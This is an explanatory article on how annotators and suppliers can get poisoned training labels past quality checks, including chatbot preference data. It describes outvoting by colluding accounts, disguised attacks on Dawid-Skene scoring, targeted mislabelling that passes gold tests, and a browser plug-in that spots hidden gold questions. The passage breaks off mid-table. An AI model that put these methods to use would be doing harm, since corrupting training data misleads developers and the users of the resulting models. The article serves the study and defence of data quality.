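# Attacks on the Quality Checks That Catch Bad Training Labels

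## How bad labels are caught, and who might want them missed

Data labelling means attaching answers, called labels, to the examples a machine-learning model learns from. A label may be a category ("this email is spam"), a rating, or a choice of the better of two chatbot replies. Annotators are the people or programs that supply labels, and the requester is the organisation that orders and checks them. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the labels, and ordinary training treats wrong labels the same as right ones. If annotators mark every message from one scammer as harmless, the model learns to classify them as harmless.

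Wrong labels are common even where nobody intends harm. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects error estimates for several widely used datasets: about 6% for ImageNet (labelled images), 24% for TACRED (relations between people and organisations in text) and up to 30% for GoEmotions (comments sorted by emotion). Such errors can make the trained model worse, and they also distort test scores, because tests use the same kind of labels. Someone who mislabels on purpose can make every error push the model in the same direction, whereas honest mistakes tend to scatter and partly cancel out.

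### How labelling is bought

A requester can get labels from a crowd, a vendor or its own employees. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial-data company Bloomberg, compares the three. A crowd consists of people who pick up small tasks on an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. It is the cheapest option, but the requester can do little to supervise individual annotators or even talk to them. Vendors supply workers under contract and can handle private data, while employees suit the most sensitive or difficult jobs. Tseng and colleagues also warn that paying per item encourages speed, whereas a flat rate tied to quality measures encourages care.

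The requester may not know who is doing the work. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) reports an interview in which a researcher complained that a well-known platform had been forwarding jobs to about 50 other platforms, and that very few papers mentioned it.

By 2026, supplying training data to AI companies was a large industry. Mercor, a start-up that sells such data, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms.

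Much of this work is now more complex than tagging pictures. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a Mercor contractor given the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions a chatbot user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers called the buyer only "the client". 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on data companies, reports the same shift in demand, from plain labels to whole tasks with verifiers, the programs or scoring rules that grade a model's attempts. Annotators who write grading criteria are writing part of the answer key, which requesters have often reserved for experts.

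### The four standard checks

A **gold question** is an item whose answer the requester already knows. Experts answer a small number of these items in advance, and the items and their answers form the golden set. The requester mixes them into the ordinary work, and a program compares each annotator's answers with the experts'. Anyone who scores below a pass mark goes back for training or loses the job. On the CrowdFlower platform, every page of work included one gold question and the requester set the minimum accuracy, according to a tutorial by Su Lab. Tseng and colleagues recommend that gold questions make up at least 5% of the items, look just like the rest, and change regularly.

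Those recommendations are expensive to follow, because experts have to produce the answers and the requester pays annotators for work that adds nothing to the dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) points out that keeping the gold set small conflicts with nearly everything else that makes it good, such as rarely showing the same question twice. The answers also need to be balanced. If nine gold questions in ten have the answer "no", an annotator who always answers "no" scores 90%. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found this imbalance to be the biggest threat to gold testing.

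In an **agreement** check, the requester gives the same item to several annotators, who work separately, and scores each annotator by how well their answers match the others'. The majority answer usually becomes the label. Daniel and colleagues describe a method that treats annotators as cheaters if they disagree with the majority more than 67% of the time. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) instead uses a relative rule, marking annotators as spammers if their agreement with others falls outside the standard deviation for the task.

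Raw agreement can mislead, because people also agree by luck. Two annotators who each answer "safe" at random nine times in ten will agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For those two annotators it comes out at zero. No such correction turns agreement into accuracy, though. Klie and colleagues stress that high agreement shows only a consistent process, and annotators can be consistently wrong. The check also depends on their working apart, and Tseng and colleagues suggest giving each annotator the items in a different order, so that no two face the same item at the same time.

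An **automatic filter** is a program that flags suspect labels from patterns in the data or in a trained model. The simplest filters check how quickly people work. *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY* (2021), a project to transcribe speech, blocked anyone who finished two or more tasks in under ten seconds. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) searched for annotators who kept giving one answer, repeated a pattern or guessed at random. Of the 29 it flagged on Mechanical Turk, 22 were less accurate than average and seven were not. More complex filters train a model and flag labels to which it assigns a low probability. Some of these rely on a trusted set, a small set of examples that the requester assumes to be correct. Klie and colleagues advise that a person confirm what any filter flags.

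**Audits.** An audit sample is a subset of finished labels that the requester draws for a second person or program to review. The reviewer marks each label right or wrong, and the share marked wrong estimates the error rate. The sample can be random, or it can start with the items on which annotators disagreed. Tseng and colleagues want reviewers to look at some of the unanimous items as well.

It is hard to say how common these checks are in commercial work. For research, Klie and colleagues read 314 papers that introduced text datasets with human labelling or validation. About half reported an agreement figure, 18% an error rate from inspection, 11% automatic checks and 9% gold questions. A third reported no estimate of quality, although some of these projects may have checked their labels without saying so.

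### Who might want bad labels missed

Requesters designed these checks mostly to catch errors by tired or lazy annotators. Other people may also want bad labels to get through, and they differ in what they can see and change.

| Adversary | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Worker saving effort | Their own queue of items, sometimes a score | Their own labels |
| Saboteur | The same | Their own labels, with time and care to spend on the deception |
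| One person with many accounts | Several queues, including items that recur across them | Several supposedly independent labels on one item |
| Data supplier | The order, whole batches and the results of its own checks | Who does the work and what reaches the requester |
| Insider | The answer key, or the items up for review | The key, or the reviewer's verdict |

The most familiar case is a worker who saves effort, usually just to be paid for less work. According to *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY*, spammers often rush through as many tasks as they can before the platform removes them. That project paid blocked workers for the tasks they had already finished, as good practice requires, but it also kept those labels in the final dataset, so catching spammers did not remove their bad labels. Working conditions give honest people reasons to hurry too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on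 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists low wages, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their complaints.

A saboteur wants to damage or steer the model. Deliberately altering training data to do this is called data poisoning, and an annotator can do it without any technical skill. One contractor has admitted to choosing the worst answers on purpose. Because saboteurs aren't trying to save time, they can do most of the job well and avoid the haste and repetition that simple filters detect.

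Extra accounts let one person cast several votes on the same item. Separate people can get the same result by colluding, which means coordinating their answers or sharing information to pass a check. In 2018, Daniel and colleagues reviewed a large body of studies and concluded that existing platforms did not defend effectively against cheating and manipulation.

The data supplier sits between the annotators and the requester and may run the first round of checks itself, even though it wants the batch accepted. 虎嗅网 reports that AI companies have blacklisted suppliers after finding that their data was a mess. It also repeats industry hearsay that experts lend their names to machine-generated data. A requester would find such an arrangement hard to spot, because an expert's name is part of what the supplier is selling.

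An insider can corrupt training data without labeling anything. The person who writes the answer key decides what counts as correct for everyone else, and a reviewer can approve a bad label or reject a good one. Hundreds of annotators now write criteria and review each other's work, so more people are presumably in a position to do this.

### Three ways past a check

Every check compares some of the labels with some reference, and that leaves an adversary three basic moves.

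One attack is to **recognise the check** by finding out which items will be checked and labelling only those honestly. This works against gold questions that stand out or recur, and against audits whose sample the attacker can predict.

An attacker can also **imitate good work** in everything the check measures and do the harm elsewhere. An annotator can pause for a plausible time before each answer, or give the answer the majority is likely to give. The most thorough version is the clean-label attack, in which every label looks correct to a reviewer and the harm comes from inputs the attacker chose or altered.

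The remaining attack is to **corrupt the reference** that the check compares labels against. For gold questions, the reference is the answer key, and putting wrong answers into it is called golden-set poisoning. The check then rewards bad labels and penalises good ones. The reference may be the trusted set for an automatic filter, or the reviewer's judgement for an audit. The agreement check uses the other annotators' answers as its reference, so an attacker with enough accounts or friends can corrupt it without inside access.

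References can also be wrong without an adversary. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%.

### What a 70% pass mark stops

An annotator can pass a short gold test by guessing. Suppose each item has two possible answers and the requester sets the pass mark at 70%, the threshold that *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) used on CrowdFlower. With four gold questions, an annotator needs three right. There are 16 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, all equally likely for someone flipping a coin. Four have exactly three right and one has all four, so the guesser passes 5 times in 16, or about 31% of the time.

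With nineteen gold questions, the annotator needs fourteen right, and the guesser's chance of passing drops to about 3%. An honest annotator who gets 90% of items right passes the short test about 95% of the time and the nineteen-question test about 99% of the time.

The nineteen-question test is also slow. If gold questions make up 5% of the work, nineteen of them are spread over about 380 items, so a guesser submits about 361 coin-flip labels before the result is known. Putting all the gold questions in an entrance quiz avoids this but leaves later work untested. Multiple accounts weaken the test further. If ten accounts all guess, at least one passes the four-question test about 98% of the time and the nineteen-question test about 28% of the time.

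Adding more gold questions doesn't stop someone who can tell which questions are gold. That person can answer those correctly, answer the rest at random, and still pass. Checco and colleagues built a browser plug-in to identify gold questions.

A longer test also won't stop an annotator who mislabels only one kind of item, such as messages that mention a particular company, if the golden set contains no such messages. If that kind makes up 1% of the job, nineteen gold questions drawn at random will miss it about 83% of the time (0.99 to the power of 19). Even a golden set that covers every kind of item may not help, because a pass mark of fourteen allows five mistakes. With gold drawn at random, an annotator who deliberately mislabels every item of a kind that makes up 10% of the job, and labels the rest correctly, passes the nineteen-question test about 99% of the time. An honest annotator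 with 90% accuracy passes at the same rate. Adding questions makes both more likely to pass, since 90% is well above the 70% pass mark. A pass mark of 95% would exclude both, given enough questions. To tell the two apart, the requester has to look at which questions each one got wrong.

Careless errors fall on gold and ordinary items alike, so the gold score is a fair estimate of accuracy on the whole job, and more gold items make the estimate more precise. Adaptive errors depend on the check. If an annotator is careful only on gold items, the gold score does not measure accuracy on the other 95% of the work, and adding nineteen questions of the same sort as the first four does not change that. A longer test can help if the added questions cover kinds of item that the gold set missed, or are harder to recognise as gold.

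## Outvoting honest annotators, 2010 to 2021

Requesters on the early crowdsourcing platforms often relied on majority voting to avoid the cost of an answer key. Voting corrects mistakes well as long as they are independent. If five annotators each get 90% of two-answer questions right, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.9% of questions.

Coordinated answers are a different matter. Suppose the requester draws five annotators at random for each item, and a fifth of the accounts in a large pool belong to a bloc that always votes together. The chance that the bloc holds at least three of the five votes is

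$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058$$

so it decides about 6% of items whatever anyone else answers. With 40% of the pool it decides about 32%. Honest mistakes add to the damage. If the honest annotators are 90% accurate and the bloc votes for the wrong answer everywhere, the majority label is wrong on about 14% of items with a 20% bloc and 43% with a 40% bloc.

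Collecting more votes per item helps against a small bloc. With nine votes per item, the 20% bloc controls 2% of items, but the 40% bloc still controls 27%. Once the bloc makes up more than half the pool, extra votes help it.

Researchers knew early on that annotators might coordinate. *Mechanical Cheat* (Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux, 2012) catalogued cheating on crowdsourcing platforms. It covered bots and people who answered more or less at random, and described how individuals or groups could attack a task despite the defences of the time. Later defences concentrated on random answers. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reviewed methods for removing spammers and found that most assumed a spammer who guesses or keeps giving the same answer.

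### Scoring the annotators and the answers together

Majority voting gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. The usual remedy was a statistical method that Dawid and Skene had published in 1979, which estimates both the right answers and each annotator's accuracy when neither is known. The method, an example of expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the answers and uses it to score the annotators. It then weights their votes by those scores to re-estimate the answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

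For questions with two answers, 0 and 1, the program gives annotator $k$ two reliability scores. The first, $\alpha_k$, is the estimated chance that $k$ votes 1 when the true answer is 1. The second, $\beta_k$, is the chance that $k$ votes 0 when the true answer is 0. If $\omega_m$ is the current probability that the answer to item $m$ is 1, and $x_m^k$ is the annotator's vote on it, then

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sum_m \omega_m x_m^k}{\sum_m \omega_m},\qquad \beta_k=\frac{\sum_m (1-\omega_m)(1-x_m^k)}{\sum_m (1-\omega_m)}$$

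where the sums run over the items that $k$ labelled. The program then updates each $\omega_m$ with Bayes' rule. It multiplies together the chances of all the votes on that item if the answer were 1, does the same for 0, weights each product by how common that answer is in the dataset, and compares the two.

In the example below, A, B and C are honest but make mistakes, and one person runs both D and E. The right answer is 1 for items 1, 2, 3 and 7, and 0 for the rest.

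| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Share voting 1 | Probability of 1 after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The program starts by using the share of votes for 1 on each item as the probability that the answer is 1. The shares add up to 3.6 over seven items, so it estimates that the answer is 1 about 51% of the time. A voted 1 on items 2, 3, 4 and 7, whose shares add up to 2.4, so $\alpha_A$ is 2.4/3.6, or 0.67. The same calculation for A's votes of 0 gives a $\beta_A$ of 1.8/3.4, or 0.53. B and C made as many mistakes as A and get the same scores. D and E each get an $\alpha$ of 0.67 and a $\beta$ of 0.82.

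On item 7, the product for answer 1 is 0.51 × 0.67³ × 0.33², or about 0.017. For answer 0 it is 0.49 × 0.47³ × 0.82², or about 0.034. The probability that the answer is 1 drops to 0.33, then to 0.08 after a second round. The program has replaced the right answer, which three honest annotators chose, with the answer from two accounts run by one person.

D and E achieved this by labelling the first six items correctly. The votes would look exactly the same if D and E were experts and the other three had all got a hard item 7 wrong, and in that case overruling the majority would be right. No formula that uses only these votes can distinguish the two situations.

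### The attack under disguise

Miao and colleagues turned this weakness into a general attack. Their attacker knows the scoring method and every honest label, and picks labels for the malicious accounts to solve

$$\max_{\tilde X}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left(x_m^{a}\neq x_m^{b}\right)+\lambda\sum_{k'=1}^{K'}\left(\alpha_{k'}+\beta_{k'}\right)$$

$\tilde X$ stands for the labels from the $K'$ malicious accounts, and $x_m^b$ and $x_m^a$ are the final answers to item $m$ before and after the attack. The first sum counts the answers that changed. The second adds up the malicious accounts' reliability scores. $\lambda$ is the weight given to those scores, and was 1 in the experiments.

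Any change to the labels changes everyone's scores, so the attacker has to run Dawid and Skene's method inside the search. Miao and colleagues first let the malicious labels take any value between 0 and 1. They adjusted the labels in whichever direction raised the total, recalculated the scores and repeated, then rounded each label to 0 or 1.

The resulting accounts agree with the honest annotators on items where they cannot outvote them. This earns them high scores, which help them sway items where the vote is close. Cruder attacks do much worse. An account that always contradicts the honest answer gets very low scores. With only two possible answers, it can even help the requester, because the formula counts its votes as evidence for the opposite answer. An account that guesses scores about 0.5 and has almost no influence.

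Miao and colleagues added simulated attackers to three sets of real crowd labels.

| Dataset | Question | Items | Honest annotators | Honest labels per item | Answers changed with 27% malicious accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duchenne Smile | Does this face show a smile of real enjoyment? | 2,134 | 64 | about 8 | nearly 50% |
| Product | Do two descriptions refer to the same product? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | no more than 30% |
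| Sentiment | Is this tweet positive about a company? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | no more than 2% |

Twenty labels per item evidently made the Sentiment data hard to attack. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since Duchenne Smile had more labels per item than Product and was still damaged more. People probably disagree more about smiles than about product descriptions, which leaves more close votes that an attacker can change. On Duchenne Smile, two accounts giving 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the answers, or at least 213. Each account gave fewer labels than the average honest annotator.

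It is generous to assume that the attacker knows every honest label. Miao and colleagues defend this assumption as a worst case and suggest that someone could eavesdrop on the annotators' connections. They also tested attackers who saw the honest labels for as few as 30% of the items. The disguised accounts still did more damage than the cruder ones and kept their high scores, although the advantage shrank.

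### How other scoring methods hold up

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared eight ways of combining votes, using a set of tweets about companies, the Product data and synthetic data. They also changed the measure of success from the number of changed answers to the number of correct ones, because some answers are wrong before an attack and changing them can improve the dataset.

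Dawid and Skene's method was among the most robust when the malicious accounts answered everything wrongly. It and similar statistical methods resisted small numbers of attackers well, but their accuracy fell to zero once attackers made up somewhere between 40% and 50% of the annotators. At that point the attackers' answers dominate the first guess at the correct labels, so the honest annotators get the low scores. The attack was more effective against these methods when the accounts disguised themselves slightly by answering some questions correctly, but too much disguise weakened it because most of their labels were then correct.

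The ranking changed when attackers mislabelled only a chosen set of items (a fifth of the Product data or a tenth of the tweets) and answered everything else correctly. Dawid and Skene's method was now among the worst at protecting the chosen items. Overall accuracy rose as attackers joined, because they labelled the other items correctly, so a requester who tracked only that figure would think the dataset was improving. LAA-S, a neural network with no explicit score for each annotator, did better on the chosen items, as did a version of majority voting that penalises suspicious disagreement.

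Tahmasebian and colleagues say that attacks requiring full knowledge "may not be a realistic threat", but their own targeted attack doesn't require it. The attacker has to know the right answers to the items in their own queue, as any competent annotator would, but doesn't need to know how other people voted. With few malicious accounts, this attack could do more harm than the optimised one, which sacrifices some damage to be harder to detect.

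Attackers might also learn by trial and error. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes such an attack on crowd-sensing, in which people's devices report measurements such as traffic speeds. The attackers see only their own readings and the published results, and improve their false reports over repeated attempts. Labelling projects seldom show annotators the final labels, but decisions to accept or reject work could provide a similar, weaker signal.

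Ratings on a numeric scale are open to the same attack. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied methods that average the ratings and give more weight to annotators who stay close to the average. They kept every false rating within the range of the honest ones, so that it would not stand out as an outlier, and had the attacker abandon items that were too hard to shift. In one dataset, 38 annotators rated the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. When 10% of annotators were malicious, the average squared error on the attacked texts reached 93.69, which means a typical shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale. In a separate comparison with 20% malicious annotators, the attackers received higher weights than the honest annotators.

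Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings for an item from lowest to highest, splits them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, which limits the effect of a few extreme ratings. The second removes the annotators whose absence would change the results most. The second worked better, but the requester has to know that an attack is happening and how many annotators are malicious. If everyone were honest, it would remove good annotators. Both defences became less effective as the share of attackers grew.

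### A rule still in use in 2026

Requesters still screen annotators by agreement. For *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight annotators per post. They required annotators to have an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Even so, only 75% and 71% of labels in the first two large batches matched the majority, below the expected 80%. A few very active annotators were labelling without reading.

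Rizoiu and colleagues then compared each annotator's labels with the majority of the other annotators' labels. They flagged anyone who matched less than 25% of the time and had those posts labelled again, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches they admitted only annotators who had matched at least 50% of the time over 20 or more labels.

The rule dealt with the problem it was written for, but a coordinated bloc would pass it. If honest annotators match the majority about 80% of the time, someone who labels 70% of posts honestly and lies about the rest will match about 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), even if none of the lies ever match. That rate rises further when enough of the bloc labels the same post, because its members then form the majority and the honest annotators are counted as disagreeing. An annotator who always chose "neither" would also match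 far more than half the time, since that was the final label for 78% of posts.

Rizoiu and colleagues discarded any post on which fewer than five of the eight annotators agreed, so a bloc could remove posts from this dataset as well as mislabel them. If a bloc made up 20% of a large pool and the requester assigned annotators at random, it would hold five or more of the eight votes on about 1% of posts. It would hold exactly four on another 4.6%, enough to get the post discarded. With 40% of the pool, the figures would be 17% and 23%. Only 225 of the 5,024 final labels were pro-Brexit, so a bloc that targeted pro-Brexit posts could shrink that category without getting any false labels accepted.

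### Random assignment and looking for blocs

Random assignment prevents a bloc from gathering on the items it cares about. Suppose 1,000 items get five votes each, and a bloc casts 1,000 of the 5,000 votes. If annotators can choose their items, the bloc can place three votes on each of 333 items and decide a third of the dataset. Random assignment from a large pool cuts that to about 58 items. This requires the requester to control the assignment, which is doubtful when a platform passes jobs on to other platforms. Random assignment also protects less if one person with many accounts has taken over much of the pool, because a bloc with 40% of the votes would still decide nearly a third of the items.

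The requester can also look for accounts that agree suspiciously often, but random assignment makes this harder. Suppose 100 annotators label 10,000 items, with five votes on each. Any two annotators will share only about 20 items. Two honest annotators who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of two-answer items, and they have a 1.9% chance of agreeing on all 20. A pool of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, so about 94 honest pairs would agree perfectly by chance. The requester can get more evidence by testing larger groups or by using information from outside the labels, such as shared internet addresses. Members of a bloc can make themselves harder to detect by disagreeing with one another on items they do not care about.

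Many detection methods also rely on the assumption that disguised attackers exploit. Miao and colleagues point out that two earlier schemes for finding sophisticated attackers classify people who agree with the majority as normal. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a more recent design for crowd-sensing, explicitly aims to resist colluding participants. It estimates a participant's reputation as the share of their tasks that succeeded. In labelling, an annotator who lied about one item in twenty could score 95% on that measure, so reputation alone would not expose the lies. Adding a few trusted ratings to the crowd's would at least give the program a reference that the bloc doesn't control.

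### Paying for honesty without gold questions

A requester can instead try to make collusion unprofitable. Peer prediction schemes pay annotators based on how their answers relate to other people's, so the requester needs no gold questions. The simplest version pays an annotator for matching one other person, which can reward collusion.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, illustrate the problem with reviews of a plumber, which work much like labels. A client earns $2.62 if her bad review matches another client's bad review, $1.54 if two good reviews match, and nothing otherwise. As long as the other client is honest, telling the truth pays about $1 more than lying, whether the work was good or bad. Honest clients earn about $1.40 each on average. But if everyone agrees to write a bad review however good the work was, each client earns $2.62.

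Jurca and Faltings' solution compares each review with at least four others and pays more for matching all but one of them than for matching them all. Good plumbers occasionally do bad work, so honest reviews tend to include an exception. People who always give the same answer therefore miss the higher payment. The scheme depends on the requester knowing roughly how often honest people disagree. They add that no payment scheme can prevent collusion if one person controls every account.

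These calculations assume that colluders want money. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) allows for saboteurs who coordinate and ignore their pay, alongside annotators who respond to it. The scheme pays each annotator according to an estimate of how much their answers reveal about other people's answers or, in a version built on Dawid and Skene's model, about the true label. An annotator who always gives the same answer earns almost nothing, because that answer reveals nothing.

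The proof requires many similar tasks and very few saboteurs. The general version relies on a learning algorithm guaranteed to work only if at most one source in 900 is corrupted, and the Dawid-Skene version lowers the limit to one in 2,700 or less. A bloc with 20% of the pool is 180 times the larger limit. The scheme may still work beyond the limits Schoenebeck and colleagues could prove, and a better learning algorithm would raise them. Their guarantee concerns the pay of the self-interested annotators, and they leave finding and punishing the saboteurs to future work.

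Other schemes tolerate more attackers under different assumptions. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) considers people who submit trained classifiers instead of labels, and proves that honesty remains worthwhile while the adversarial share $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}>\frac{1-\alpha^*-\beta^*}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the honest participants' error rates on the two classes, and the starred versions are the lowest achievable rates. If honest participants are wrong 20% of the time on each class and the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the scheme tolerates just under 40% adversaries. If honest participants are wrong 35% of the time, it tolerates less than 25%. Crowds therefore get the least protection on difficult items, where votes are also close. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) describes another collusion-resistant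 scheme. It is for two-answer tasks and works only if everyone labels the same number of items in each round.

In *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (2020), Li, Wang and colleagues use "collusion-proof" to describe a payment scheme that stops skilled workers from secretly passing their tasks to less skilled ones. The scheme would not stop several accounts from agreeing on a false label. Li, Wang and colleagues assume that each worker's quality is fixed and that the requester knows how costs rise with workload, and they tested the scheme only in simulations.

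An attacker may also have more to gain from the false labels than from the pay for the work. Jurca and Faltings let the requester set how much more honesty must pay than lying, so the difference can offset outside rewards. That could deter annotators whose outside reward is small. But if a false label is worth hundreds of dollars to a competitor, the requester would have to add a comparable amount to the pay for honest labels and offer it to everyone, because it doesn't know who the saboteurs are.

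## Finding the hidden gold questions, 2009 to 2021

A requester with an answer key has to keep annotators from noticing which questions it covers. In 2009 a group of internet users publicly tried to exploit this weakness in reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs. The test was also a huge labelling project, because people transcribed old books and newspapers as they took it.

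*reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described a system that showed each user two distorted words from scanned pages, in random order. One was a control word with a known answer, and the other was a word that text-recognition software had failed to read. Users had to type both, but the system could check only the control word. If they got it right, the system recorded their other answer as a vote. When the first three people to see an unknown word agreed with each other, but with neither of two text-recognition programs, that word became a control word for later users.

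Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes how members of the online group Anonymous tried to get past reCAPTCHA while rigging Time magazine's poll of the world's most influential people. Time had added reCAPTCHA to the poll, which stopped the group's automated voting. The members worked out that one word in each pair was a control, and tried typing that word correctly while entering "penis" for the other, unknown word. If enough unknown words ended up with that answer, a program could get through by typing it every time.

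It didn't work, and they fell back on voting by hand. They wrote tips for telling the control word from the other word by its appearance and type, so that they had to type only the control word correctly. According to Music Machinery, this doubled their speed. Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, said people generally did "a so-so job" of telling the two words apart.

Von Ahn and colleagues had considered false answers in 2008 and called such an attack infeasible, because a program guessing three control words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would succeed once in 10¹⁵ attempts. That calculation doesn't apply to people, who passed the test about 96% of the time. The number of other users protected reCAPTCHA from people. Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the service handled over 400 million tests a week and sent each word to several users at random. The group submitted about 200,000. Even if they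 had done so in one week and typed the same false answer every time, they would have supplied 0.05% of the answers, and all of the first three answers for about one word in eight billion. With a hundred times as many submissions, the rate would have been about one word in 8,000, before any other filter.

A paid labelling job may have only a few hundred annotators, so a group of the same size would be a much larger share of the workforce. The golden set is also far smaller than 100,000 words.

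### Generating gold questions

In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, a cheaper way to make gold questions. People write a small number of questions, and a program turns them into many more with known answers. Suppose annotators have to say whether a phone number belongs to a particular shop. A program could take a verified listing, swap in another shop's number, and record "no" as the right answer. It could do this hundreds of times without further expert work.

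A larger set of gold questions lets the requester test more often without repeating any. But generated questions can resemble one another, so an attacker can look for near-matches as well as exact repeats.

### Pooling what annotators have seen

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) presents an attack that works even when gold questions look exactly like the rest. A requester needs only a few answers to each ordinary question but has to reuse a small set of gold questions to test every annotator, so the gold questions appear more often. No annotator sees the same gold question twice, so one working alone wouldn't notice the repetition, but a group can detect it by comparing the questions they were shown.

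In one example, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones and runs on CrowdFlower's default settings. Each annotator starts with a quiz of ten gold questions and then works through pages of ten questions, one of them gold. Three annotators answer each ordinary question. The number of times each gold question appears then depends on how long annotators keep working.

| Pages per annotator | Annotators needed | Times each ordinary question appears | Average times each gold question appears |
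|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 3 | 73 |
| 3 | 222 | 3 | 29 |
| 9 | 74 | 3 | 14 |

The annotators install a browser plug-in to share what they see. It removes the annotator's identity and other changing details from the page, splits the page into separate questions and computes a fingerprint of each. The fingerprint is a string of bits made from overlapping runs of three words, and similar questions get similar fingerprints. The plug-in sends the fingerprints to a server, which groups those that nearly match and counts the reports in each group. This lets the server match generated questions that differ only slightly, such as sums with different numbers. To avoid merging different questions, the server can treat any two on the same page as distinct.

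The server then tests whether the counts look like one population or a mixture of two, with ordinary questions clustered around a low number and gold questions around a higher one. It gives no warnings until it has at least 30 samples and two groups fit the counts better than one. After that, the plug-in shows each annotator the probability that a question is gold. Annotators can choose how cautious to be, weighing the little extra work a false alarm creates against the risk of losing the job if they miss a gold question.

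The annotators never share their answers, and nobody can reconstruct the questions from the fingerprints. Checco and colleagues also described a version without a central server, which would be harder for a platform to block.

### How soon the gold stands out

Checco and colleagues estimated that after 50 annotators had each completed one page, the group would recognise a gold question more than 99.9% of the time. Their rule was deliberately strict. It counted a question as recognised only after it had more reports than an ordinary question could get, which means at least four reports if each ordinary question receives three answers.

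The rule they state gives a lower figure. Each annotator sees 11 of the 100 gold questions, so the number of reports of any one gold question follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and a probability of 0.11:

$$P(X\geq 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{50}{k}(0.11)^k(0.89)^{50-k}\approx 0.81$$

Even the chance that at least one of the 50 annotators has seen the question is only 99.7%. Under the four-report rule, reaching 99.9% would take about 114 annotators. The same calculation does match another result from Checco and colleagues. If gold questions equal 16% of the ordinary ones and each annotator completes three pages, it gives about 19% recognition a quarter of the way through the job, and they report less than 20%.

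The lower figure barely weakens the attack, because the plug-in doesn't need such a strict rule. After 50 annotators, most ordinary questions have not appeared. If the platform hands them out at random, treating any question with three reports as gold would catch about 92% of the gold questions and wrongly flag about three of the 2,000 ordinary ones.

An even simpler method works on these settings, since every question in the entrance quiz is gold. Someone who opened ten accounts would see about 65 of the 100 gold questions in the quizzes alone. If they recorded those questions, a further account could answer them correctly and guess at everything else. With two possible answers per question, that account would average about 83% on the gold questions in its later pages, well above the 70% pass mark. The requester could prevent this by using separate gold questions for the quiz, but would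 have to pay for them.

### Replaying the attack on real jobs

Checco and colleagues replayed the logs of two finished jobs to avoid disrupting a live one. In those jobs, annotators had read sentences from political texts, assigned each sentence to a policy area and placed it on a left-right scale. The gold questions had the same design as the others, so an attacker could identify them only by how often they appeared.

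In the simulation, everyone uses the plug-in. They work as they did in the original logs until it starts giving warnings, then spend time only on questions with at least a 50% probability of being gold. They do as well on the flagged gold questions as they originally did, and they randomly answer any gold questions that the plug-in misses.

| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
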